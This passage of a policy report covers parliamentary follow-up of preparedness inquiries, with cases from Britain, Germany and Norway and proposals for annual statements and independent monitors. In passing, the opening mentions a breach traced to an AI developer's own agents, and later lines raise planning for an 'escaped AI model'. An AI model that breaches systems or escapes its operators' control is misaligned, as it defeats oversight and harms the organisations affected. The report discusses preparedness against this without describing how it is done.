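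A committee could apply the same five steps to the Hugging Face breach and ask what British officials would have done on each day before OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents.

### Rehearsing something that has never happened

One objection is that nobody can rehearse a truly new event. Cygnus appears to confirm this, because officials practised for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. A rehearsal can even do harm if it leaves people confident in the wrong plan. Jones told the Lords committee that officials had adapted their influenza plan quickly in many respects, but were catching up where Covid-19 behaved differently, and may have made decisions that a more specific plan would have led them to reconsider.

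But much of what Cygnus exposed had little to do with influenza. Social care would have been short of capacity in any pandemic that filled the hospitals. Earlier in 2016, health officials had held a smaller exercise, Alice, on an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. It raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing that became central in 2020. The participants had not predicted Covid-19, but trying a different disease was enough to bring up different problems.

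This is a reason to vary the scenario, as Mengesha and colleagues do, and to withhold part of it from the participants. An organiser could announce a cyber attack and reveal halfway through that no person is directing it. This would test whether officials notice that their assumptions were wrong and can adjust their response.

An exercise can show whether the phone number for the containment engineers is right, whether anyone has the authority to act on their advice, and whether hospitals know what to do when their computers fail. A tabletop discussion cannot show that a technical method of containment works, so engineers would have to test that separately. An exercise also probably reveals little about how an AI system much more capable than people would behave, because a person playing an escaped model can only do what a person would think of.

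## What happens after the report

Officials had acted on only eight of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus when Covid-19 arrived. A committee's recommendations can also go unimplemented, because the committee usually has no power to carry them out. Its members have to persuade ministers, win a vote in the full chamber, or keep asking until somebody acts.

### Replies, debates, bills and money

In Britain, ministers normally reply to a committee's report in writing within two months and answer each recommendation in turn. The US executive has no general duty to answer a congressional committee's report, but federal agencies must tell Congress within 180 days what they have done about recommendations from GAO, Congress's audit office.

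A debate comes next if there is time. In the Commons, the committee chairs who question the Prime Minister also choose which reports members debate, according to the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *The effectiveness and influence of the select committee system* (2019). A minister has to answer in person, but most of these debates end without a decision. Debates can also come late. The Lords debated Lord Arbuthnot's report on extreme risks thirteen months after he published it.

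Ministers find it harder to rely on generalities in a follow-up hearing than in a written reply, because members can read out the reply, ask what has happened since, and ask again when the answer is vague.

Committee members can have more effect if a relevant bill is already going through Parliament. In 2012, after banks had rigged a benchmark interest rate, both Houses set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a temporary joint committee. The government was already preparing a banking bill, and the commission examined the draft. It published its main report in June 2013, and ministers added several of its proposals to the bill, which became law that December. One of these proposals made it a crime for senior bankers to make reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail.

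The Institute for Government, a British think tank, used more than forty interviews to study three committees, including the banking commission. It identified six sources of influence and advised committees to spend more time on the "softer" ones. The banking commission also had both a public scandal and a bill to amend, which few committees have at once.

A committee on preparedness might soon have a bill to amend too. Ministers have promised a defence readiness bill for late in the current session of Parliament, and members could try to add a power to shut down servers running an escaped AI model. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is further along, so there is less time to change it.

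Legislators can also withhold money. In Britain only ministers can propose spending, and the Commons last voted down one of their requests in 1919. Congress has much more freedom to control spending. In December 2025 it held back a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until his department handed over video of military strikes on boats and several overdue reports. Congress could do the same to the Department of Homeland Security if the department has not produced the strategy and held the exercise that the 2022 Act on catastrophic risk requires.

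### When the committee no longer exists

A temporary committee in the House of Lords ceases to exist when it publishes its report. Its clerks move to other work, and its members lose the power to call witnesses, so they cannot question anyone about the government's reply when it arrives two months or more later. This happened to Lord Arbuthnot's committee in 2022 and will happen again when ministers reply to the National Resilience Committee.

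Former committee members can still submit questions, speak in debates and propose amendments, but they do so as individuals. If a minister gives one of them a poor answer, the eleven colleagues who read the same evidence no longer sit together to press for a better one.

The Lords has a partial remedy in its Liaison Committee, which sometimes reopens the work of a committee that has finished. In 2020 it returned to a temporary committee's 2018 report on AI and called for a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy. Andy Burnham announced one almost six years later. These reviews usually involve a short round of evidence, so they are good for finding out what ministers have done but leave little time to press them on what they haven't.

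### How often governments accept recommendations

The best-known British research on what follows a committee report is *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013), by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of University College London. The study covers seven Commons committees, including those on defence, health and home affairs, from 1997 to 2010. Benton and Russell classified recommendations by how much change each would require, compared them with the government's replies, and looked for evidence that the government had carried them out. They also interviewed more than 50 people, including MPs, committee staff, ministers and officials.

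Governments accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations addressed to them and carried out a similar share. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often, but about a third of those for significant change did too, which is more than one might expect given that committees can only recommend.

Other figures are higher. Caygill cites a 1993 study by Hawes in which governments accepted 60 per cent of committees' recommendations on environmental policy. GAO reports that US agencies carry out roughly three quarters of its recommendations within four years. GAO's rate is not directly comparable with those for parliamentary committees, because many of its recommendations are narrow and technical, such as asking an agency to keep better records, and an agency can accept them without changing its policy.

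Caygill notes that researchers have criticised the acceptance of recommendations as a measure of influence since at least 1985. The rate depends on what counts as acceptance. In their 2022 reply to the Lords, ministers accepted nine of 30 recommendations outright and eighteen "in principle", so the acceptance rate was 30 per cent or 90 per cent, depending on whether the second group is included. Ministers may also accept a proposal they already planned to carry out, and a committee can raise its acceptance rate by asking for less.

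The measure also misses a good deal of influence. Benton and Russell's interviewees described officials who took more care over a policy because they might have to defend it before a committee, an effect that does not appear in any recommendation. A government may also reject an idea and adopt it years later under another name.

An inquiry's influence also depends on its subject. The Commons Justice Committee of 2010 to 2015 influenced penal policy more through niche inquiries, or ones it started early, than through inquiries into the government's flagship reforms. This is mildly encouraging for preparedness, because few ministers have publicly opposed planning for an escaped AI model, so they can write a plan without reversing their position.

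Anyone following up a report needs to know what would count as acting on its recommendations. The table shows real recommendations with invented replies.

| Recommendation | A reply that sounds like acceptance | What to check a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a Cabinet minister for resilience | "Responsibility is already clear at the highest level" | Can one named minister overrule a department? |
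| Make essential businesses run stress tests | "We encourage firms to test their plans" | Which firms ran a test, and what failed? |
| Make AI developers report incidents | "We are working closely with developers" | Does the law set a deadline, and how many reports have arrived? |
| Publish the findings of each exercise within three months | "We share lessons with our partners" | When did the last exercise end, and when did the findings appear? |

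### The German pandemic scenario

Since 2010, German law has required the federal interior ministry to report every year to the Bundestag, the national parliament, on the results of a risk analysis for civil protection. The first two reports dealt mainly with organisation and method. The third, the federal government's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (Bundesregierung, 2013), contained two scenarios, a pandemic and a flood from melting snow.

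The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, led the work on the pandemic scenario. The planners invented a virus called Modi-SARS, modelled on the coronavirus that had strained several countries' health systems in 2003. In the scenario, it spreads from Asia, and infected travellers reach Germany before the World Health Organization sends its first official warning. Two of them have contact with many people. The authorities carry out their plans quickly and well, but the virus spreads too fast for them to stop it.

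In the scenario, the first wave peaks after about 300 days, when 6 million people in Germany are ill and the health system cannot cope. Two weaker waves follow before a vaccine becomes available three years after the first cases. The planners assumed that roughly one patient in ten would die and estimated at least 7.5 million deaths. They also expected manufacturers to run short of medicines and protective equipment. They rated the scenario "bedingt wahrscheinlich", or conditionally likely, which means it would be expected once in 100 to 1,000 years.

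Covid-19 was far less deadly. About 170,000 people in Germany died with it in the first three years, and a vaccine arrived within one. But the planners had chosen the right family of virus, which their British counterparts had not, and they had foreseen repeated waves and shortages. A German television programme said that the analysis read like a blueprint for the coronavirus crisis, as quoted in Die Linke's *Schlussfolgerungen der Bundesregierung aus der Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012 bezüglich eines Corona-Pandemie-Ausbruchs*. (Die Linke is the Left party.)

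#### What happened between 2013 and 2020

Federal officials gave the scenario to the sixteen states and briefed their health authorities on it. The states run disaster protection in peacetime, while the federal government is responsible for protecting civilians in war. They had agreed to treat very large disasters as a shared responsibility, but without changing the law or either side's duties, so each could expect the other to buy a stockpile of masks. Germany revised its pandemic plan in 2017, but it remained a plan for influenza. When hospitals ran short of protective equipment in the spring of 2020, the federal government had no central reserve. It decided to create one that June.

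The planners wrote that they had not ranked the scenarios or recommended precautions, because deciding which risks to accept was a political process. They said politicians and senior officials would have to compare the scenarios with the protection the country wanted, and then decide whether to do more. But the law only required the ministry to inform the Bundestag, and did not oblige ministers to report what they had decided or members to ask about it.

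Members of the Bundestag took an interest in civil protection. In 2008 four members from four different parties published a green paper that warned of a pandemic. The planners cited a Bundestag debate of March 2012 as a reason for doing the analysis properly. The Bundestag's interior committee held a hearing on 13 January 2020, two weeks before Germany confirmed its first case of Covid-19, according to an expert's later statement to the Bundestag. There is much less public evidence that members pressed ministers about Modi-SARS in particular. The Left party did not ask the government what it had concluded from the analysis until 2020, and ministers were still answering questions about it that November (Bundesregierung, 2020).

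Thinking about Modi-SARS may still have helped the staff of the institute that led the analysis, which also advised the government during the real pandemic. Germany came through the first wave with far fewer deaths than Britain. Even if a committee had read the report in 2013, it might have dismissed 7.5 million deaths as far-fetched, or prepared for a disease so severe that cheaper precautions looked pointless.

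Even so, members could easily have asked in any year how many masks the country had and who would pay for more, since the planners had predicted a shortage of protective equipment. Members also had many other papers to read. A footnote in a later risk report on the Bundestag's website lists seven such reports between 2010 and 2016, covering different hazards. A legislature that orders reports like these could also require a committee to hold a hearing on at least one scenario a year, and require the minister to say within six months which shortages the government intends to fix and which it will accept.

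### Norway and its security service

Norway's case went differently because a permanent committee was already in place to receive the report. Riksrevisjonen, the Auditor General's office, works for the Storting, the Norwegian parliament. On 11 December 2025 it published *Resource utilisation and efficiency in the Norwegian Police Security Service (PST)*, an audit of the police agency responsible for domestic intelligence and security. The auditors concluded that PST was inadequately equipped for current threats. They rated the justice ministry's failure to give it the necessary means "sterkt kritikkverdig", or severely blameworthy, a grade that Riksrevisjonen says it uses very rarely.

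The auditors' analysis of PST's spending is a good example of what a follow-up committee needs. Spending rose 85 per cent, from 891 million kroner in 2019 to 1,645 million in 2024, or about 50 per cent after inflation. The auditors also allowed for new jobs PST had taken on, such as driving the Prime Minister and escorting the royal family, and for other costs, which left an increase of only about 20 per cent. Emilie Enger Mehl, a former justice minister, told the Storting that PST's operating budget had grown by about 45 per cent in her time. Her figure was not adjusted for inflation and could be consistent with the auditors' figures.

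New powers had also come slowly. PST first suggested in 2014 that it should be able to collect and store information from open sources such as websites. It asked formally in 2020, the Storting changed the law in 2023, and the necessary regulation took effect in July 2025. The auditors accepted that laws affecting privacy take time and did not judge whether PST needed each power.

#### The hearings

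The justice minister, Astri Aas-Hansen, said she took the criticism seriously and agreed that PST had faced "great challenges", according to NewsInEnglish.no's *PST and preparedness under fire* (2025). The Storting's control and constitution committee then took up the audit and reported its findings in *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om Riksrevisjonens undersøkelse av ressursbruk og effektivitet*.

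On 6 March 2026 the committee questioned Aas-Hansen, three former ministers, and the present and former heads of PST in public. It held private hearings on 18 and 22 May, where members could discuss secret information. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre, trade unions and the heads of two PST departments gave evidence at these hearings.

Members had also received a secret version of the audit. In their public report, they sometimes cite a chapter of it or the private hearing, but say only whether it supports or contradicts the public evidence. This tells readers whether the public version is misleading without revealing the secret material. A British committee examining preparedness for an engineered pathogen could do the same.

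All the committee's members, including the four from the governing Labour Party, endorsed the auditors' verdict on the ministry. In June, according to the news aggregator Head Topics, the committee went further and directed severe criticism at Støre's government and at Mehl, the strongest criticism the Storting can make short of a vote of no confidence. The committee objected that the government had not proposed enough money for PST, and criticised Monica Mæland, a Conservative former minister, for not knowing enough about PST's warnings. Julie Stuestøl, the Green member who led the committee's work, said that PST could not plan ahead when much of its money came in mid-year budget revisions.

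About six months passed between the audit's publication and the committee's verdict, which is fast for an inquiry into a secret service. The committee already existed, and it started with figures the ministry had checked. But the Storting votes on the budget every year, so the parties on the committee share some responsibility for the sums they criticised. It is too early to know whether PST will get steadier funding.

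After the terrorist attack in Norway in July 2011, two inquiries criticised the outdated technology of the Police Security Service (PST), and the control committee said it expected PST to act on this. In 2025 auditors found that weak IT systems were still making PST less effective.

### Three ways to keep asking

Legislatures can make follow-up routine instead of relying on somebody to remember. British politicians have tried or proposed an annual statement by ministers, an independent monitor created by law, and a permanent committee with a duty to check progress.

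#### An annual statement

In December 2022 the British government promised to give Parliament a yearly statement on civil emergency risks and its performance. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, made the first on 4 December 2023. He reviewed the year's progress on the government's resilience plans and announced a training academy for emergency planners and a website to help households prepare. The Labour government has continued to report roughly once a year, but in a different form. It presented a new action plan in July 2025 and a progress report in July 2026. The progress report covered the past year's emergencies and changes to the secret risk assessment.

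A statement takes little beyond officials' time and an hour or so in the chamber. But ministers choose what to put in it, so they can describe a new academy at length and leave out an exercise that went badly. The promise to make statements is not in law either, so a later government could stop making them.

Baroness Wheatcroft, who has a business background, said in a Lords debate in July 2026 that she had noticed a tendency in companies to think a risk was dealt with once it was on the register, according to Westminster Brief. A yearly statement could encourage the same habit. Ministers would find it harder to leave out bad news if Parliament made them fill in the same table every year, showing the number of lessons from exercises not yet acted on, the age of each main plan and the size of each stockpile.

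#### An independent monitor

Lord Harris opened the same debate by calling for a law on both defence readiness and national resilience. It would require departments, public bodies, councils and large businesses to prepare, and to report regularly on what they had done. An independent body "a bit like the Climate Change Committee" would judge whether their progress was adequate. He described this as marking the government's homework, and conceded that the minister might not like it.

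The Climate Change Committee is a panel of experts that Parliament created in 2008. It reports to Parliament every year on whether Britain is cutting its emissions fast enough, and ministers must reply by a legal deadline. The committee costs a few million pounds a year, mostly for staff. A preparedness monitor would probably cost about the same, plus the cost of letting its experts handle secret material.

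Ministers of both main parties have resisted an independent monitoring body, including the one the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended, partly because they think it would make it less clear who is responsible. A more serious difficulty is that such a body, like the proposed New Zealand commissioner, would mostly have to judge plans for events that have not happened.

The Climate Change Committee monitors Britain's emissions and also assesses whether the country is ready for floods, heatwaves and other effects of a warmer climate. The second task is much closer to emergency preparedness, and the committee has had less success with it. In 2023 it spoke of a "lost decade" in adapting to climate change. Ministers had to answer this public criticism, but the committee could not make them act. A new monitor would need definite standards to measure against, such as the NATO standards on civil preparedness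 that ministers have already accepted.

#### A committee with a duty to review

A chamber could instead tell a permanent committee to revisit every report on preparedness at set intervals until the government has carried out the recommendations or openly rejected them. Norway comes close. Auditors examined its controls on exports of weapons technology in the 2020–21 parliamentary session and again in 2024–25. The control committee has also revisited a 2022 audit of how well buildings and transport could withstand a changing climate, according to Stortinget.

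In 2020, the Commons Health and Social Care Committee proposed a panel of independent experts to rate the government's progress on its own promises. The panel uses the four grades that inspectors give to hospitals, from "outstanding" to "inadequate". MPs therefore don't have to judge technical evidence themselves, and journalists can report a grade in a sentence.

A duty to review past recommendations would require a few more clerks and experts and a good deal of members' time, which is the main objection. Checking old promises earns members less attention than opening a new inquiry, and a committee that had to review every recommendation might fill its calendar with minor ones. The duty could cover only the five or six most important recommendations, which the committee that wrote them would choose before disbanding.

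Ministers can also refuse to cooperate. In the July debate, another peer complained that the Cabinet Office would not send a minister or an official to a Commons committee that wanted to ask about a secret intelligence assessment of threats to food supplies. Committees may also find it hard to know whom to call. A backbench MP told the Commons in 2026 that Britain had spread responsibility for resilience so thinly that "no single Minister owns the problem", according to Westminster Brief (2026). He preferred Denmark's approach, a resilience ministry created in August 2024, although he admitted it was too early to say whether it worked better. If one minister were responsible, a reviewing committee could at least ask that person the same questions each year.

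Lord Harris wanted annual reports, a monitor and committees in both Houses. A monitor could supply evidence that a busy committee lacks time to collect, and the committee could call in a minister who ignored the monitor. If ministers keep refusing to create a monitor, the National Audit Office could do part of the monitor's job under its existing powers, though it cannot question the merits of a policy.
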